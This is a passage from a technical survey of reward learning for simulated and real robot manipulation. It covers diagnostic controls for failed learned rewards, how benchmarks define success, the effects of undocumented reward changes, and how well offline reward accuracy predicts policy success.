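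The co-trained policies mostly stayed in the inner room, which left few comparisons for the outer room. A network can then give some outer cell a very high reward by accident, and a policy calculated from that reward goes to that cell. Different networks tend to make this mistake in different cells, so averaging their rewards can help. Suppose one network gives an outer cell a reward of 20, the other four give it 1, and the inner room earns 10. The average for the outer cell is 4.8, so the best policy stays in the inner room. Averaging would not help if all five networks made the same mistake, as they might if the data were misleading.

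### When only the co-trained policy succeeds

It is debatable whether a reward has failed if its co-trained policy does the task but fresh policies trained on it do not. If the goal is a policy for the exact environment used in training, the reward may not have failed. The researcher can keep the policy and discard the reward, as McKinney and colleagues acknowledge. It could even be unreasonable to expect more of the final reward, because the procedure only required it to be accurate on the policy's current behaviour, and the judge could correct it whenever that behaviour changed.

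McKinney and colleagues reply that such a procedure has learned a policy from preferences, with a temporary reward as an aid, and has not really learned a reward function. Many researchers want a reward they can reuse, for example with a stronger learning algorithm or a different network, and for them the fresh policy is the relevant test.

Both positions are reasonable because one concerns the policy and the other concerns the reward. The success rate of the co-trained policy is the right measure of a method for producing policies, but it does not support a claim that the learned reward captures the task. Even someone who only wants the policy has a reason to train a few new ones from scratch on the learned reward. If they fail by exploiting a mistake in the reward, the co-trained policy might find the same mistake with further training.

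A fresh policy can also fail because the reward gives it too little guidance at the start. McKinney and colleagues suspect this happens in HalfCheetah, whereas in their grid world a mistakenly high reward attracts the policy. True returns are low in both cases, but the learned returns, which the last control measures, would differ.

### Scoring a good policy with the learned reward

This control requires a policy that does the task well. It can be the one trained on the true reward, a scripted policy or, if the failed policy was trained fresh, its co-trained counterpart. The researcher runs the successful policy and the failed one from the same starting positions and adds up the frozen learned reward over each episode.

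Suppose the good drawer policy has an average learned return of 300, and the policy trained on the learned reward never opens the drawer. If the failing policy's learned return is 340, the learned reward caused the failure, as it did with Tien and colleagues' spinning arm. If it is 120, the failing policy is at least 180 points short of the best policy under the learned reward, so training caused the failure, as it did in one of their HalfCheetah failures.

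When comparing returns, the researcher must also freeze any rescaling of the reward. SAC maximises discounted reward plus an entropy bonus, so a small difference in plain learned return may only reflect the different objective. If the returns are close, the researcher should recalculate them with the discount and the bonus included.

It also helps to use several good policies, because the learned reward may score one way of opening the drawer high and another low. Wang and colleagues go further and propose a metric that scores a whole ranked series of policies.

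If a policy earns a low learned return, the reward could still have a serious flaw that the policy was too poorly trained to exploit. The reward could also be correct but hard to learn from, for example if it were zero until the drawer was fully open. The researcher can test this by starting training from the good policy instead of a random one. If the success rate falls while the learned return rises, the reward is flawed. If the policy continues to succeed, the reward is at least right about behaviour close to the good policy's, and the difficulty is in reaching that behaviour.

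### Combining the results

The first two rows of the table also come first in practice, because the other rows are hard to interpret until the ceiling is high and the floor is low. "Learned return" means the trained policy's learned return compared with the good policy's.

| Result | Most likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Policies trained on the true reward also fail | The learner, its settings or its data | Fix these before testing any reward |
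| Policies trained on zero succeed about as often | The task or the data make the reward unnecessary | Use more varied data or a harder task |
| Low success, higher learned return | The reward | Watch the policy and ask the judge to compare its behaviour with good behaviour |
| Low success, similar learned return | The reward, which does not separate success from failure | Collect comparisons between successes and near misses |
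| Low success, lower learned return | The optimiser | Train for longer, use more seeds or start from the good policy |
| High success, similar or higher learned return | No failure | Repeat with more seeds |
| High success, lower learned return | Unfinished training | Continue and check whether success falls |

If a co-trained policy succeeds and a fresh one fails, the co-trained policy can serve as the good policy in the three rows for low success.

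The controls answer the objection about mixed causes better than the one about computing time. Suppose a researcher trains five fresh policies on each of ten candidate rewards, for 50 runs. All ten candidates can share the same controls, so training five policies on each of the true, zero and negated rewards adds only 15 runs, or 30%. Most of Li and colleagues' runs took 5.5 hours on a cloud machine, and at that rate all 65 runs would take about 360 hours. With only one candidate, the same controls would raise the number of runs from 5 to 20. Scoring a good policy takes only a few dozen test episodes and no further training, so there is little reason to omit this control.

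## Measuring success in simulated manipulation tasks

The controls in the previous section all compare success rates. A success rate depends on the task's success condition, the benchmark version and how the researcher picks and tests the policy. Two papers' success rates for opening a door may therefore measure different things.

### What the benchmarks count as success

In nearly all of Meta-World's 50 tasks, an attempt succeeds when an object comes within a set distance of its goal. Yu, Quillen and colleagues chose this distance separately for each task, such as 2 cm for pressing a button, 5 cm for pushing a puck and 8 cm for opening a door. A few tasks have other conditions, like moving a lever to within 7.5° of its target angle or hammering a nail 9 cm into a block. Yu, Quillen and colleagues also trained SAC on each task separately with the true reward, and it learned all 50 to some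 degree, so some success is possible on every task.

ManiSkill, a family of benchmarks with more varied objects, often adds a condition on motion, such as requiring an opened drawer to come to rest. Under such a condition, a policy that knocks an object through its goal does not succeed.

Robomimic measures how well a policy learns from demonstrations that people recorded by steering a simulated arm. Its tasks include lifting a cube, moving a can to a bin and fitting a nut over a peg, and some of its datasets mix demonstrations from skilled and less skilled operators. LIBERO has 130 tasks with written instructions and tests whether a robot can use what it learned on some tasks to learn others. Its success conditions are logical statements about the scene, for example that the bowl is on the plate.

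Meta-World's true reward changes from step to step, so a simulated teacher can use it to compare two failed segments. LIBERO's built-in reward is given only when the task is complete. A simulated teacher that summed this reward over each segment would label any two failed segments a tie, so the researcher would need human judges or a separately written reward to get useful labels.

### Why success is a better yardstick than return

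Scoring a policy with the same learned reward that trained it would be circular. The true return avoids this problem, but its scale is arbitrary. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, trained SAC on ten Meta-World tasks, saved policies at four stages of training and measured both return and success. Policies that succeeded about half the time had very different returns:

| Task | Success rate | True return |
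|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever | 52% | 382 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 52% | 490 |
| Close a window | 48% | 669 |
| Close a faucet | 51% | 1,451 |

An average of returns over these tasks would depend mostly on the faucet. An average of success rates gives each task the same weight.

Return and success can also move in opposite directions on a single task. The table shows the window policy after 70,000 training steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, its return rose from 669 to 906, but its success rate fell from 48% to 14%.

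The reward formula may explain how a policy can earn a high reward and still fail. At each step, the policy earns up to 10 points, depending on how close the window is to its goal and how close the hand is to the handle. Success requires the window to be within 5 cm of the goal, but the reward barely changes at that threshold. If the window started 20 cm from its goal, a policy that holds it 6 cm away earns up to 9.8 points per step but fails.

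In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) noticed a similar gap between return and success rate on Meta-World's Door Open task. Their method, PPL, trains a policy directly on comparisons between segments, without a separate reward network, and accounts for which policy produced each segment. PPL had the highest return on this task but a relatively low success rate. On all four datasets, it opened the door less often than P-IQL, which first learns a reward and then trains a policy on it offline. The success rates were 39% for PPL against 48% for P-IQL, 49% against 59%, 26% against 32%, and 34% against 44%.

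Cho and colleagues suspect that the hand-written reward is imprecise enough for a policy to exploit. A step on which the door is not yet open earns

$$R = 2h + 1.6m + 6.4L,$$

where $h$ measures how well the hand is placed at the handle, $m$ is 1 once the door has left its frame, and $L$ rises towards 1 as the door approaches its full angle of 120°. A step that meets the success condition earns 10.

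Suppose one policy swings the door to 60° by step 50 of a 250-step episode and holds it there, with the handle still more than 8 cm from its goal. $L$ is then about 0.29, so each of the remaining 200 steps earns up to 5.4 points, for a total of about 1,090. A second policy grips the handle for 225 steps, earning at most 2.3 points per step, and then holds the door fully open for the last 25. It succeeds in every episode but earns only about 770 points.

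A high return with a low success rate doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the reward, though. Faster success also raises the return, so a policy that opens the door quickly in half of its attempts can get a higher return than one that always opens it slowly.

The flaw in the reward matters mainly for imperfect policies. Cho and colleagues trained a SAC agent on the hand-written reward until it succeeded every time, then used its critic to label the segments. A step with the door open earns at least as much as any other step, so the best policy under this reward does open the door. A half-trained policy may get only partway. If such a policy has a high true return and a low success rate, the learned reward may accurately copy a true reward that gives too much credit for partial progress. The true return is therefore worth reporting beside the success rate.

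### Undocumented changes to Meta-World

Sometime after Meta-World's first release, new reward functions replaced the original ones without documentation. McLean and colleagues investigated the consequences in *Meta-World+*. Under the original rewards (V1), a step of the pick-and-place task earns slightly less than zero at the start and about 1,200 on success. Under the newer rewards (V2), a step earns between 0 and 10.

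Researchers then compared success rates from policies that had trained on different rewards. McLean and colleagues reran three methods for training one policy on ten tasks, using both versions:

| Method | Published success | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

All the published figures come from the paper that introduced MOORE, where MOORE leads Soft Modularization by 17 points. But MOORE's result used the V2 rewards, while the figure for Soft Modularization matches the rerun with the V1 rewards. When both methods use the same rewards, Soft Modularization is ahead, by 10 points with V1 and by 2 with V2. The reward version is probably not the only reason the published and rerun figures differ, since PaCo fell at least 12 points short of its published figure with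 both versions.

Changing the version changes the success rate that a learned reward is compared against. If training on the true reward succeeds 71% of the time with V1 and 85% with V2, a learned reward that reaches 80% is better than the true reward with V1 but somewhat worse with V2. The version can also change a simulated teacher's labels.

Even within the same version, a task's name is a poor guide to its difficulty. Cho and colleagues and Taranovic and colleagues both tested an earlier method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), on Door Open, where CPL's inventors had reported a success rate of 80%. Cho and colleagues got 76% when they reran it on the original data, but between 17% and 29% on four datasets of their own. Taranovic and colleagues got 71% with 500 comparisons. Like CPL's inventors, they had changed the tasks by randomising the hand's starting position and removing past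 observations from the state.

McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers state the software version and run the baselines themselves instead of copying published numbers. Their release of Meta-World includes both sets of rewards as options.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

A simulated teacher that always picks the segment with the higher true reward represents a person poorly, so Lee and colleagues built one with adjustable flaws in *B-Pref*.

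If both segments have a total true reward below a threshold, the program skips the question, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful. If the totals are very close, it answers that the segments are equally good. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry model with two added settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}, \qquad d = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,\big(r^A_t - r^B_t\big),$$

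where $H$ is the length of the segments and $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ it guesses, and as $\beta$ grows it stops making errors. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. As a last step, the program reverses the answer with probability $\varepsilon$.

Lee and colleagues defined six teachers, five of which have one flaw or habit each:

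| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$ | Always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Errs mostly when the totals are close |
| Mistake | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Puts about 65% of the weight on the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Declines to compare two poor segments |
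| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |

The Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the true reward. With $\beta = 1$, it often mislabels pairs of segments whose total rewards differ by half a point, but almost never pairs that differ by 200 points. Under Meta-World's V1 rewards, a single successful step of pick-and-place earns about 1,200 points, so a teacher meant to be noisy would almost never mislabel a pair in which only one segment shows a success. Papers that use this teacher should therefore report the share of wrong labels as well as $\beta$.

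Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with a PPO-based method on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the two that give wrong labels at random. On the four-legged walking robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. This may be because the Oracle has to name a winner even when two segments are almost equal, so the reward network learns to exaggerate a trivial difference.

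For the walking tasks, *B-Pref* scores a policy by its return as a percentage of the return achieved by training on the true reward. Adding a constant to the true reward changes this score. If the two returns are 400 and 800, the score is 50%. Adding 1 point to every step of a 1,000-step episode raises the returns to 1,400 and 1,800 and the score to 78%, although neither policy has changed. For the arm tasks, *B-Pref* uses Meta-World's success rates, which don't have this problem.

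A simulated teacher with one flaw shows the effect of that flaw, but people may have several at once, or may not judge clips by adding up rewards at all. Taranovic and colleagues therefore checked their simulated labels against human ones. Ten people each compared 50 pairs of clips for Button Press and 50 for Door Open, and each person's set of answers was used to train one run of every method. All eight methods did worse on Button Press and better on Door Open with human labels than with 50 simulated ones. The success rate of PAWS with a simple network fell from 82% to 56% on Button Press and rose from 65% to 86% on Door Open. The ranking of the methods was more stable than their success rates, and a version of PAWS ranked first on both tasks with both kinds of label.

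### Which policy to test, and when to count a success

An attempt can count as a success if the object is at its goal at any step, or only if it is there at the end of the episode. An arm that pushes a puck across its goal and off the table succeeds under the first definition but fails under the second. The second is usually better for judging a learned reward, because a policy that reaches the goal and then leaves it has probably found something that the reward scores higher. Reporting both success rates is easy, and a large difference between them is a reason to watch videos of the attempts.

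The researcher must also decide which stage of training to test. Yu, Quillen and colleagues reported the maximum success rate reached during training, and so did Cho and colleagues. The maximum is biased upwards because lucky tests are the most likely to produce it. If a policy's real success rate stays at 50% throughout training and the researcher tests it 20 times with 25 episodes each, the best of the 20 results will be almost 70% on average. Taranovic and colleagues reduced this bias by averaging each result over eight adjacent tests before taking the peak. In the same example, this would lower the figure to about 55%.

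A policy may also improve at first and then get worse as it begins to exploit an error in the learned reward. Reporting only the best checkpoint hides this decline, and finding that checkpoint requires measuring success. The final checkpoint, after a number of steps fixed in advance, is a fairer test of the reward, and a plot of success over the whole run is better still.

### Seeds, episodes and intervals

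Suppose a policy trained on reward A opens the drawer in 20 of 40 trials and one trained on reward B opens it in 26 of 40. The success rates are 50% and 65%, but this difference isn't clear evidence that B is better, because the 95% intervals overlap. Calculated with Wilson's formula, they run from about 35% to 65% for A and from about 50% to 78% for B.

Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a clear difference, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Its standard error is

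$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{40} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{40}} \approx 0.11,$$

which gives a range from 6 points in favour of A to 36 points in favour of B. The trials leave open which policy is better. If the true rates really were 50% and 65%, the researcher would need about 170 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

More trials would show only which of these two policies is better. To compare the rewards, the researcher has to train several policies on each, because two training runs on the same reward can produce very different policies. Suppose the 40 trials for reward A came from four policies with ten trials each, and the policies succeeded 10, 10, 0 and 0 times. The total is still 20 of 40, but an interval calculated over the four training runs spans 0 to 100%.

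With $S$ runs and $E$ test episodes per run, the standard error of the average success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{S E}},$$

where $p$ is the average success rate and $\sigma$ is how much the runs' real success rates vary. Take $p = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. Five runs with 50 episodes each give a standard error of 9.5 points. Doubling the episodes lowers it only to 9.2, while doubling the runs lowers it to 6.7. Once each policy has a few dozen test episodes, extra computing time is better spent on more seeds.

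Both *B-Pref* and *Meta-World+* use ten runs and report the *interquartile mean* with 95% intervals. The interquartile mean is the average of the results after dropping the lowest and highest quarters, so one outlying run has little influence. McLean and colleagues test each policy in 50 episodes per task, one for each goal position.

The interquartile mean is better for comparing algorithms than for testing rewards. Suppose eight policies trained on one reward have success rates of 0, 5, 80, 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100%. The ordinary mean is 68% and the interquartile mean is 86%. The two failures may be due to bad luck in training, but they may also be the only runs that exposed an error in the reward. A researcher who reports the interquartile mean should therefore also show the result of every run.

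### How *PAWS* reports its results

PAWS learns a score for each step, adds up the scores over each segment and trains the policy to imitate the segments with the highest totals. Taranovic and colleagues tested it on ten Meta-World tasks with budgets of 50 and 500 comparisons. They ran ten seeds per setting, used 25 episodes for each test and reported every result with a margin of two standard errors.

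With 500 comparisons, both versions of PAWS averaged 78% over the ten tasks, and the best competing method averaged 74%. With 50 comparisons, the better version of PAWS averaged 52% and the best competitor 50%. Margins on single tasks were as large as 15 points at this smaller budget, so the order of the top methods there is uncertain. PAWS also opened the drawer less often than plain imitation did (40–44% against 54%), which the average does not show.

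Taranovic and colleagues tested whether the differences between methods in the experiments with human labels could be due to chance. About one of their 24 comparisons would look significant by luck at the usual 5% threshold, so they applied a strict correction. After that, only the Door Open task still showed significant differences, with PAWS with a simple network doing better than five of the six methods in the test.

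Using the learned scores one step at a time, instead of adding them up over segments, lowered average success. With 500 comparisons, it fell from 78% to 67% with the simple network and to 63% with a transformer. The scores came from the same kind of training on the same comparisons, so a policy's success depended in large part on how the training method used them.

The paper's most useful table may be the one on data quality. Each dataset contains equal amounts of behaviour from four SAC policies, and the table lists each policy's training steps, return and success rate. The simulated teacher preferred the segment whose actions the best policy was more likely to take, so the labels did not come directly from the true reward, unlike those in *B-Pref*.

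The behaviour in the data succeeded 51% of the time, averaged over the ten tasks and the four policies that produced it. With 50 comparisons, PAWS did about as well overall but worse on the lever task, at 28–30% against 39%. With 500 comparisons, it was 27 points above the data's average. Readers could not tell from PAWS's success rates alone that training with 50 comparisons had produced no improvement over the data.

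## How well accuracy predicts success in manipulation benchmarks

Tien and colleagues' Reacher reward ordered 97% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time. Several papers from 2026 report both offline accuracy and success rate for the same rewards, and in most of them, policies trained on more accurate rewards succeed more often. Much of the disagreement among these results comes from differences in how the papers define accuracy and whose behaviour is in their test sets.

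### What counts as accuracy

Many newer reward functions are vision-language models, which take a video of the robot and a written instruction and output a score. They often learn from *progress* labels, which give how much of the task the robot has completed, so researchers use other measures besides preference accuracy.

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the predicted progress and the correct progress. It treats all errors of the same size alike, although some do far more damage in training. Suppose half the test episodes are failures with a correct score of 1, and the other half are successes with a correct score of 5. One reward gives every success a 4, another gives a quarter of the failures a 5, and neither makes any other mistakes. Both have an error of 0.5. The first still ranks every success above every failure, but a policy trained on the second can get full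 marks by failing in the ways that the reward scores as successes.

*Kendall's τ* compares two orderings of the same attempts. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If each tie counts as half right, it is just preference accuracy on a different scale:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

A τ of 0.64 therefore corresponds to 82%.

*Value-order correlation* (VOC) is the correlation between the scores a reward gives to the frames of a video and the order of those frames in time. It uses only videos of successful attempts. A reward that counted frames would have a perfect VOC of 1, but it would give a success and a failure of equal length the same final score.

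Real rewards can come close to this. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, fine-tuned a general vision-language model on a collection of robot failures and corrections. The fine-tuned model had a VOC of 0.73 but a τ of only 0.10, which corresponds to an accuracy of 55%. Before any fine-tuning on this collection, their own reward model, Robometer, had a lower VOC of 0.65 but an accuracy of 72%.

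### Progress error and final success

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more accurate reward trains a better policy. They used three Robomimic tasks and fine-tuned a vision-language model to give each complete episode a progress score from 1 to 5. They measured error on held-out episodes for the original model and for versions saved at several stages of fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning to convergence with each one. Lower error correlated with higher final success, with a coefficient of 0.83. In a linear fit, the error would account for about 69% of the variation in success.

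All of these rewards were versions of one model, from untrained to fully trained. Most of them probably differed in overall competence, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. A researcher usually has to choose between finished rewards with similar errors, and a correlation measured over such a wide range of competence is little help with that choice.

The robot was also limited to actions that a pretrained policy could have produced. Lee and colleagues used DSRL, which keeps the weights of a pretrained diffusion policy fixed and learns which random noise the policy should start from. This restriction probably kept the robot's behaviour close to the held-out episodes, whereas the Reacher arm started from random movement and could reach any speed. This explanation is an inference, because Lee and colleagues did not train an unrestricted policy on the same rewards.

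The same experiments compared three kinds of learned reward: success or failure, continuous progress, and progress in five levels. Both progress rewards trained policies nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, but the learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. The true signal also has only two values, so the learned version did worse because of its mistakes. These mistakes may do more harm because mistaking a failed episode for a success gives it the full reward, while a mistake about progress may be off by only one level.

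### Two rewards on a real robot

Lee and colleagues then built RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 real-robot videos with human-checked progress scores. They evaluated 22 vision-language models on it, including their own, RoboReward 8B. They used two of the models to train a WidowX robot arm, again with DSRL, and compared the results with those from training on a person's judgement of success.

| Reward | Error on RoboRewardBench | Moves toy monkey onto towel | Opens drawer |
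|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | – | 75% | 90% |

The reward with the lower error trained the better policy on both tasks. But there were only two learned rewards, so ranking them by error and by policy success would give the same order half the time by chance. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the true rate behind the measured 50% could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

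The examples of Gemini's mistakes are more informative than its average error. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to one side and the drawer stayed shut, and its description of the video had the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. It also gave 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey hanging above the towel, but only 2 to one that opened the drawer. The two scores that were too high are the more harmful mistakes, since training favours overrated behaviour.

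### The choice of test videos can change the ranking

RoboRewardBench combines videos from many robots and laboratories, and its overall ranking of models does not hold for every part. On videos of the WidowX arm, the type used in the experiment above, RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.770, while GPT-5 mini had 0.530. Gemini Robotics-ER was better than RoboReward on some other parts. Lee and colleagues did not train a policy with GPT-5 mini, so it is unknown whether the overall error or the error on WidowX videos would have better predicted the policy's success.

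How the failures were produced also matters. Public robot datasets contain mostly successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures from successful videos by pairing them with instructions the robot had not carried out or by cutting them off before the end. Removing these artificial failures from the training data of their smaller model raised its error on the whole benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena, the part of the benchmark with real policies' attempts scored by people, the error hardly changed (0.806 with the artificial failures and 0.797 without). The whole benchmark contains many similar artificial failures, so it is unclear how much of the large improvement would carry over to training a policy.

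Preference accuracy depends just as much on the choice of pairs. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on videos from robots and scenes outside its training data. Its accuracy was 97.6% when the two videos showed different tasks and only one matched the instruction, but 82.5% when both showed the same task and one did it better. Training a policy on a single task mostly requires the second kind of comparison.

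### Cubes that change colour

In Hwang and colleagues' cube test, a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube is always the same colour, so a reward can predict every preference from colour alone. The researchers swapped the colours between fitting the reward and using it, so the change was known in advance.

In their method, the reward network turns a segment into a vector $\phi$, and a language model turns the judge's reason (here, "the cube is larger") into a vector $\psi$. The method separates the part of $\phi$ that points in the direction of the reason:

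$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi.$$

The method fits the judge's choice using only the part of the vector named in the judge's reason. In the strict version, training also pushes the rest of the vector to contribute equal reward to both segments, so that colour cannot explain the preference. A looser version only trains the named part to matter more than the rest.

These are the results for picking up the larger cube, averaged over three seeds:

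| Reward | Accuracy, original colours | Accuracy, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from this task | 98% | 54% |
| Comparisons from two tasks | 95% | 60% |
| Two tasks, reasons as an extra training signal | 94% | 62% |
| Hwang and colleagues' method, looser version | 97% | 63% |
| Hwang and colleagues' method, strict version | 99% | 82% |

All five rewards would score almost perfectly on the ordinary test. The failure was more extreme with camera images as input. On a pulling task, the reward fitted only to that task's comparisons was 100% accurate with the original colours and 5% accurate with the swapped ones. The second figure is far worse than guessing, so the reward had learned to score the wrong cube higher.

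The learned rewards were also used to train policies offline in scenes with swapped colours. Success broadly followed accuracy on swapped pairs, and policies trained with the new method's rewards did better than those trained with the others. But one of the new method's clearest advantages in success was on the pulling task with state inputs, where its accuracy on swapped pairs was 86–87%, below the 91% of the two rival rewards.

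In a second experiment, Hwang and colleagues fitted rewards to three Meta-World tasks (pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and carrying it past a wall). They then used these rewards to train a policy on a new task, picking up and placing the puck without a wall. On the new task, both rival rewards were 55% accurate, and the two versions of the new method were 63% and 66% accurate. The new method also produced better policies, with up to twice the success rate.

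Choosing by accuracy on the three training tasks would have led to a different choice of reward. The reward with reasons as an extra signal had the highest average accuracy on those tasks, about 81%, but its accuracy was close to chance on the new task.

Hwang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.924 between accuracy under these changed conditions and policy success in Meta-World, but they compare only four kinds of reward. If they calculated the correlation from one average per kind of reward, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to nearly 1. Each accuracy figure also comes from only 100 test pairs per task, so a difference of a few percentage points could be due to the choice of pairs.

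In both experiments, the test pairs came from the conditions in which the policy would be trained. This was possible because the researchers had chosen the change themselves. But nobody knew before training the Reacher policy that the test set needed to include a fast spin.

### Learning from failed attempts

Robometer gives each video frame a progress score and also predicts which of two videos completes the task better. Liang and colleagues trained it on about a million videos from 21 types of robot, including many failures. The comparisons let it learn from failures without detailed labels, because a failed attempt can easily be ranked below a success even when its progress at each moment is hard to score. Other pairs use videos of the wrong task or successful videos that run partly backwards, as if the robot had undone its work.

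The researchers trained smaller versions on LIBERO and tested them on unseen tasks to find out what the comparisons and failures added. The last column gives τ converted to accuracy.

| Training | VOC | τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, successful videos only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 82% |
| With comparisons added | 0.90 | 0.74 | 87% |
| With comparisons and failed attempts added | 0.98 | 0.92 | 96% |

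Adding comparisons lowered the VOC while the reward became better at ranking attempts. In a similar experiment with the full training data and real robots, VOC barely changed, staying between 0.93 and 0.95 for all three versions, while accuracy rose from 66% to 82%.

Liang and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on two of the unseen LIBERO tasks, with five seeds each. Policies learned faster with the version with failed attempts than with the other two versions, and two to four times as fast as with a reward given only for success. The researchers had picked tasks on which policies trained with the success-only reward eventually succeed almost 100% of the time, so the result is about learning speed rather than final success. It also doesn't show whether VOC or τ predicts speed, because the fastest version had the best score on both.

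This experiment complements the one with Robomimic because the better reward still helped when the policies had no pretrained behaviour to keep them close to the test videos. But the experiment covers only two tasks and three related versions of one model.

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a real robot. On their new test videos, Robometer was 82% accurate and RoboReward was 75% accurate. Training with Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the policy succeeded 70% of the time after training with Robometer and 20% after training with RoboReward, which was no better than before training.

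The difference in accuracy may explain only part of this. Robometer scores every frame and has a separate output for detecting success. RoboReward was designed to score a complete episode, but in this experiment it had to supply the reward during the episode and decide when the task was finished. It often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. Average accuracy would not reflect how much harm this error could do.

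### Demonstrations are a poor test of failures

In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a reward without expert demonstrations. Their reward, eVTA₀, estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed, given what has happened so far. They fit it to a policy's own attempts, each labelled only as a success or a failure. The training target is the outcome at the last step and, at every earlier step, the model's own estimate for the next step, so information about the outcome spreads backwards as in SAC's critic.

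Before training a policy, they subtract 1 from the probability so that the policy cannot gain by taking longer.

On LIBERO, Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Robometer did better than eVTA₀ on expert demonstrations, with an average VOC of 0.98 against 0.84. eVTA₀ was more accurate on policies' attempts, which include failures. Its τ of 0.98 corresponds to an accuracy of 99%, against about 92% for the fine-tuned Robometer.

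Wu and colleagues then used different rewards to fine-tune a pretrained vision-language-action model, with 6,400 attempts for each reward. eVTA₀ raised the success rate by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points across the four groups of tasks. On LIBERO-Long, the group with the longest tasks, eVTA₀ raised it by 10.8 points, while Robometer lowered it by 13.8 points.

They consider this consistent with Robometer's weaker scores on policies' attempts. How strongly the result supports that view depends on which version of Robometer the policy experiment used, which the main text does not specify. On LIBERO-Long, the released version had an accuracy of 42% on policies' attempts, so a bad policy would not be surprising. If the experiment used the fine-tuned version, which had an accuracy of 95%, then a reward that ranked attempts very well still made the policy worse.

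Wu and colleagues measured a VOC close to zero for the released version on LIBERO, while Liang and colleagues reported 0.96 on a different group of LIBERO tasks. The scores may differ because the two teams ran the model differently.

The simplest reward in the comparison was based only on whether the attempt succeeded, so it made no mistakes about the outcome. But after training with it, success on LIBERO-Long was 1.4 points lower than at the start. A completely accurate reward can still give too little guidance when the task is long and the number of attempts is limited.

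The probability of success also depends on the policy. A half-finished grasp is more likely to succeed under a skilled policy than an unskilled one, so the correct reward changes as the policy improves. In experiments on real robots, Wu and colleagues repeatedly updated eVTA₀ with the policy's latest attempts, and success rates were 8 to 12 points higher than with a fixed reward trained on the same total data. This is consistent with the idea that a reward has to be accurate about the current policy's behaviour, but success rates alone cannot show that accuracy caused the improvement.

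Better reward learning does not always lead to a clear gain in policy quality. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) developed a faster way to choose which comparisons to request. It needed no more comparisons than the alternatives, and its confidence matched its accuracy at least as well. But they describe the policies trained offline on its rewards as competitive with those from other methods.

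### Failures that look like progress

Accuracy also varies with the task. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models need far more data on bad robot behaviour. They compared three models' rankings of real robots' attempts from RoboArena with people's rankings. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly on picking up and placing objects. Accuracy was in the low to mid 60s on turning objects and pouring, and 52–62% on using tools.

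The models tended to overrate attempts that made visible progress but broke another requirement. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and puts it on the table as instructed, but bumps the lid against a bowl it was told to avoid. In another, nuts land beside the plate during pouring. The predicted reward kept rising in both.

Part of the low accuracy could come from how the researchers ranked the attempts. They used the sum of a model's scores over all frames, while Liang and colleagues used the final score. If a robot quickly completes 60% of a task and then stalls, its scores over 100 frames add up to about 60. A robot that progresses steadily from 0 to 100% over the same number of frames gets a sum of only about 50, even though it finishes the task. The sum is the right quantity to check if reinforcement learning will maximise it, but low accuracy on that measure doesn't prove that the model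 scored the frames incorrectly.

Tian and colleagues also gave one of the models examples of failures before asking it to score new attempts. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on the simpler tasks, and adding a score for every moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain might be smaller on tasks without recorded failures.

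These experiments did not include policy training. A reward function that does not score good tool use above bad would probably train a poor policy, but the accuracy figures do not show how much the policy's success rate would fall.

### When accuracy was informative

The table separates what the experiments showed from what is only a plausible explanation of their results.

| Condition | Status |
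|---|---|
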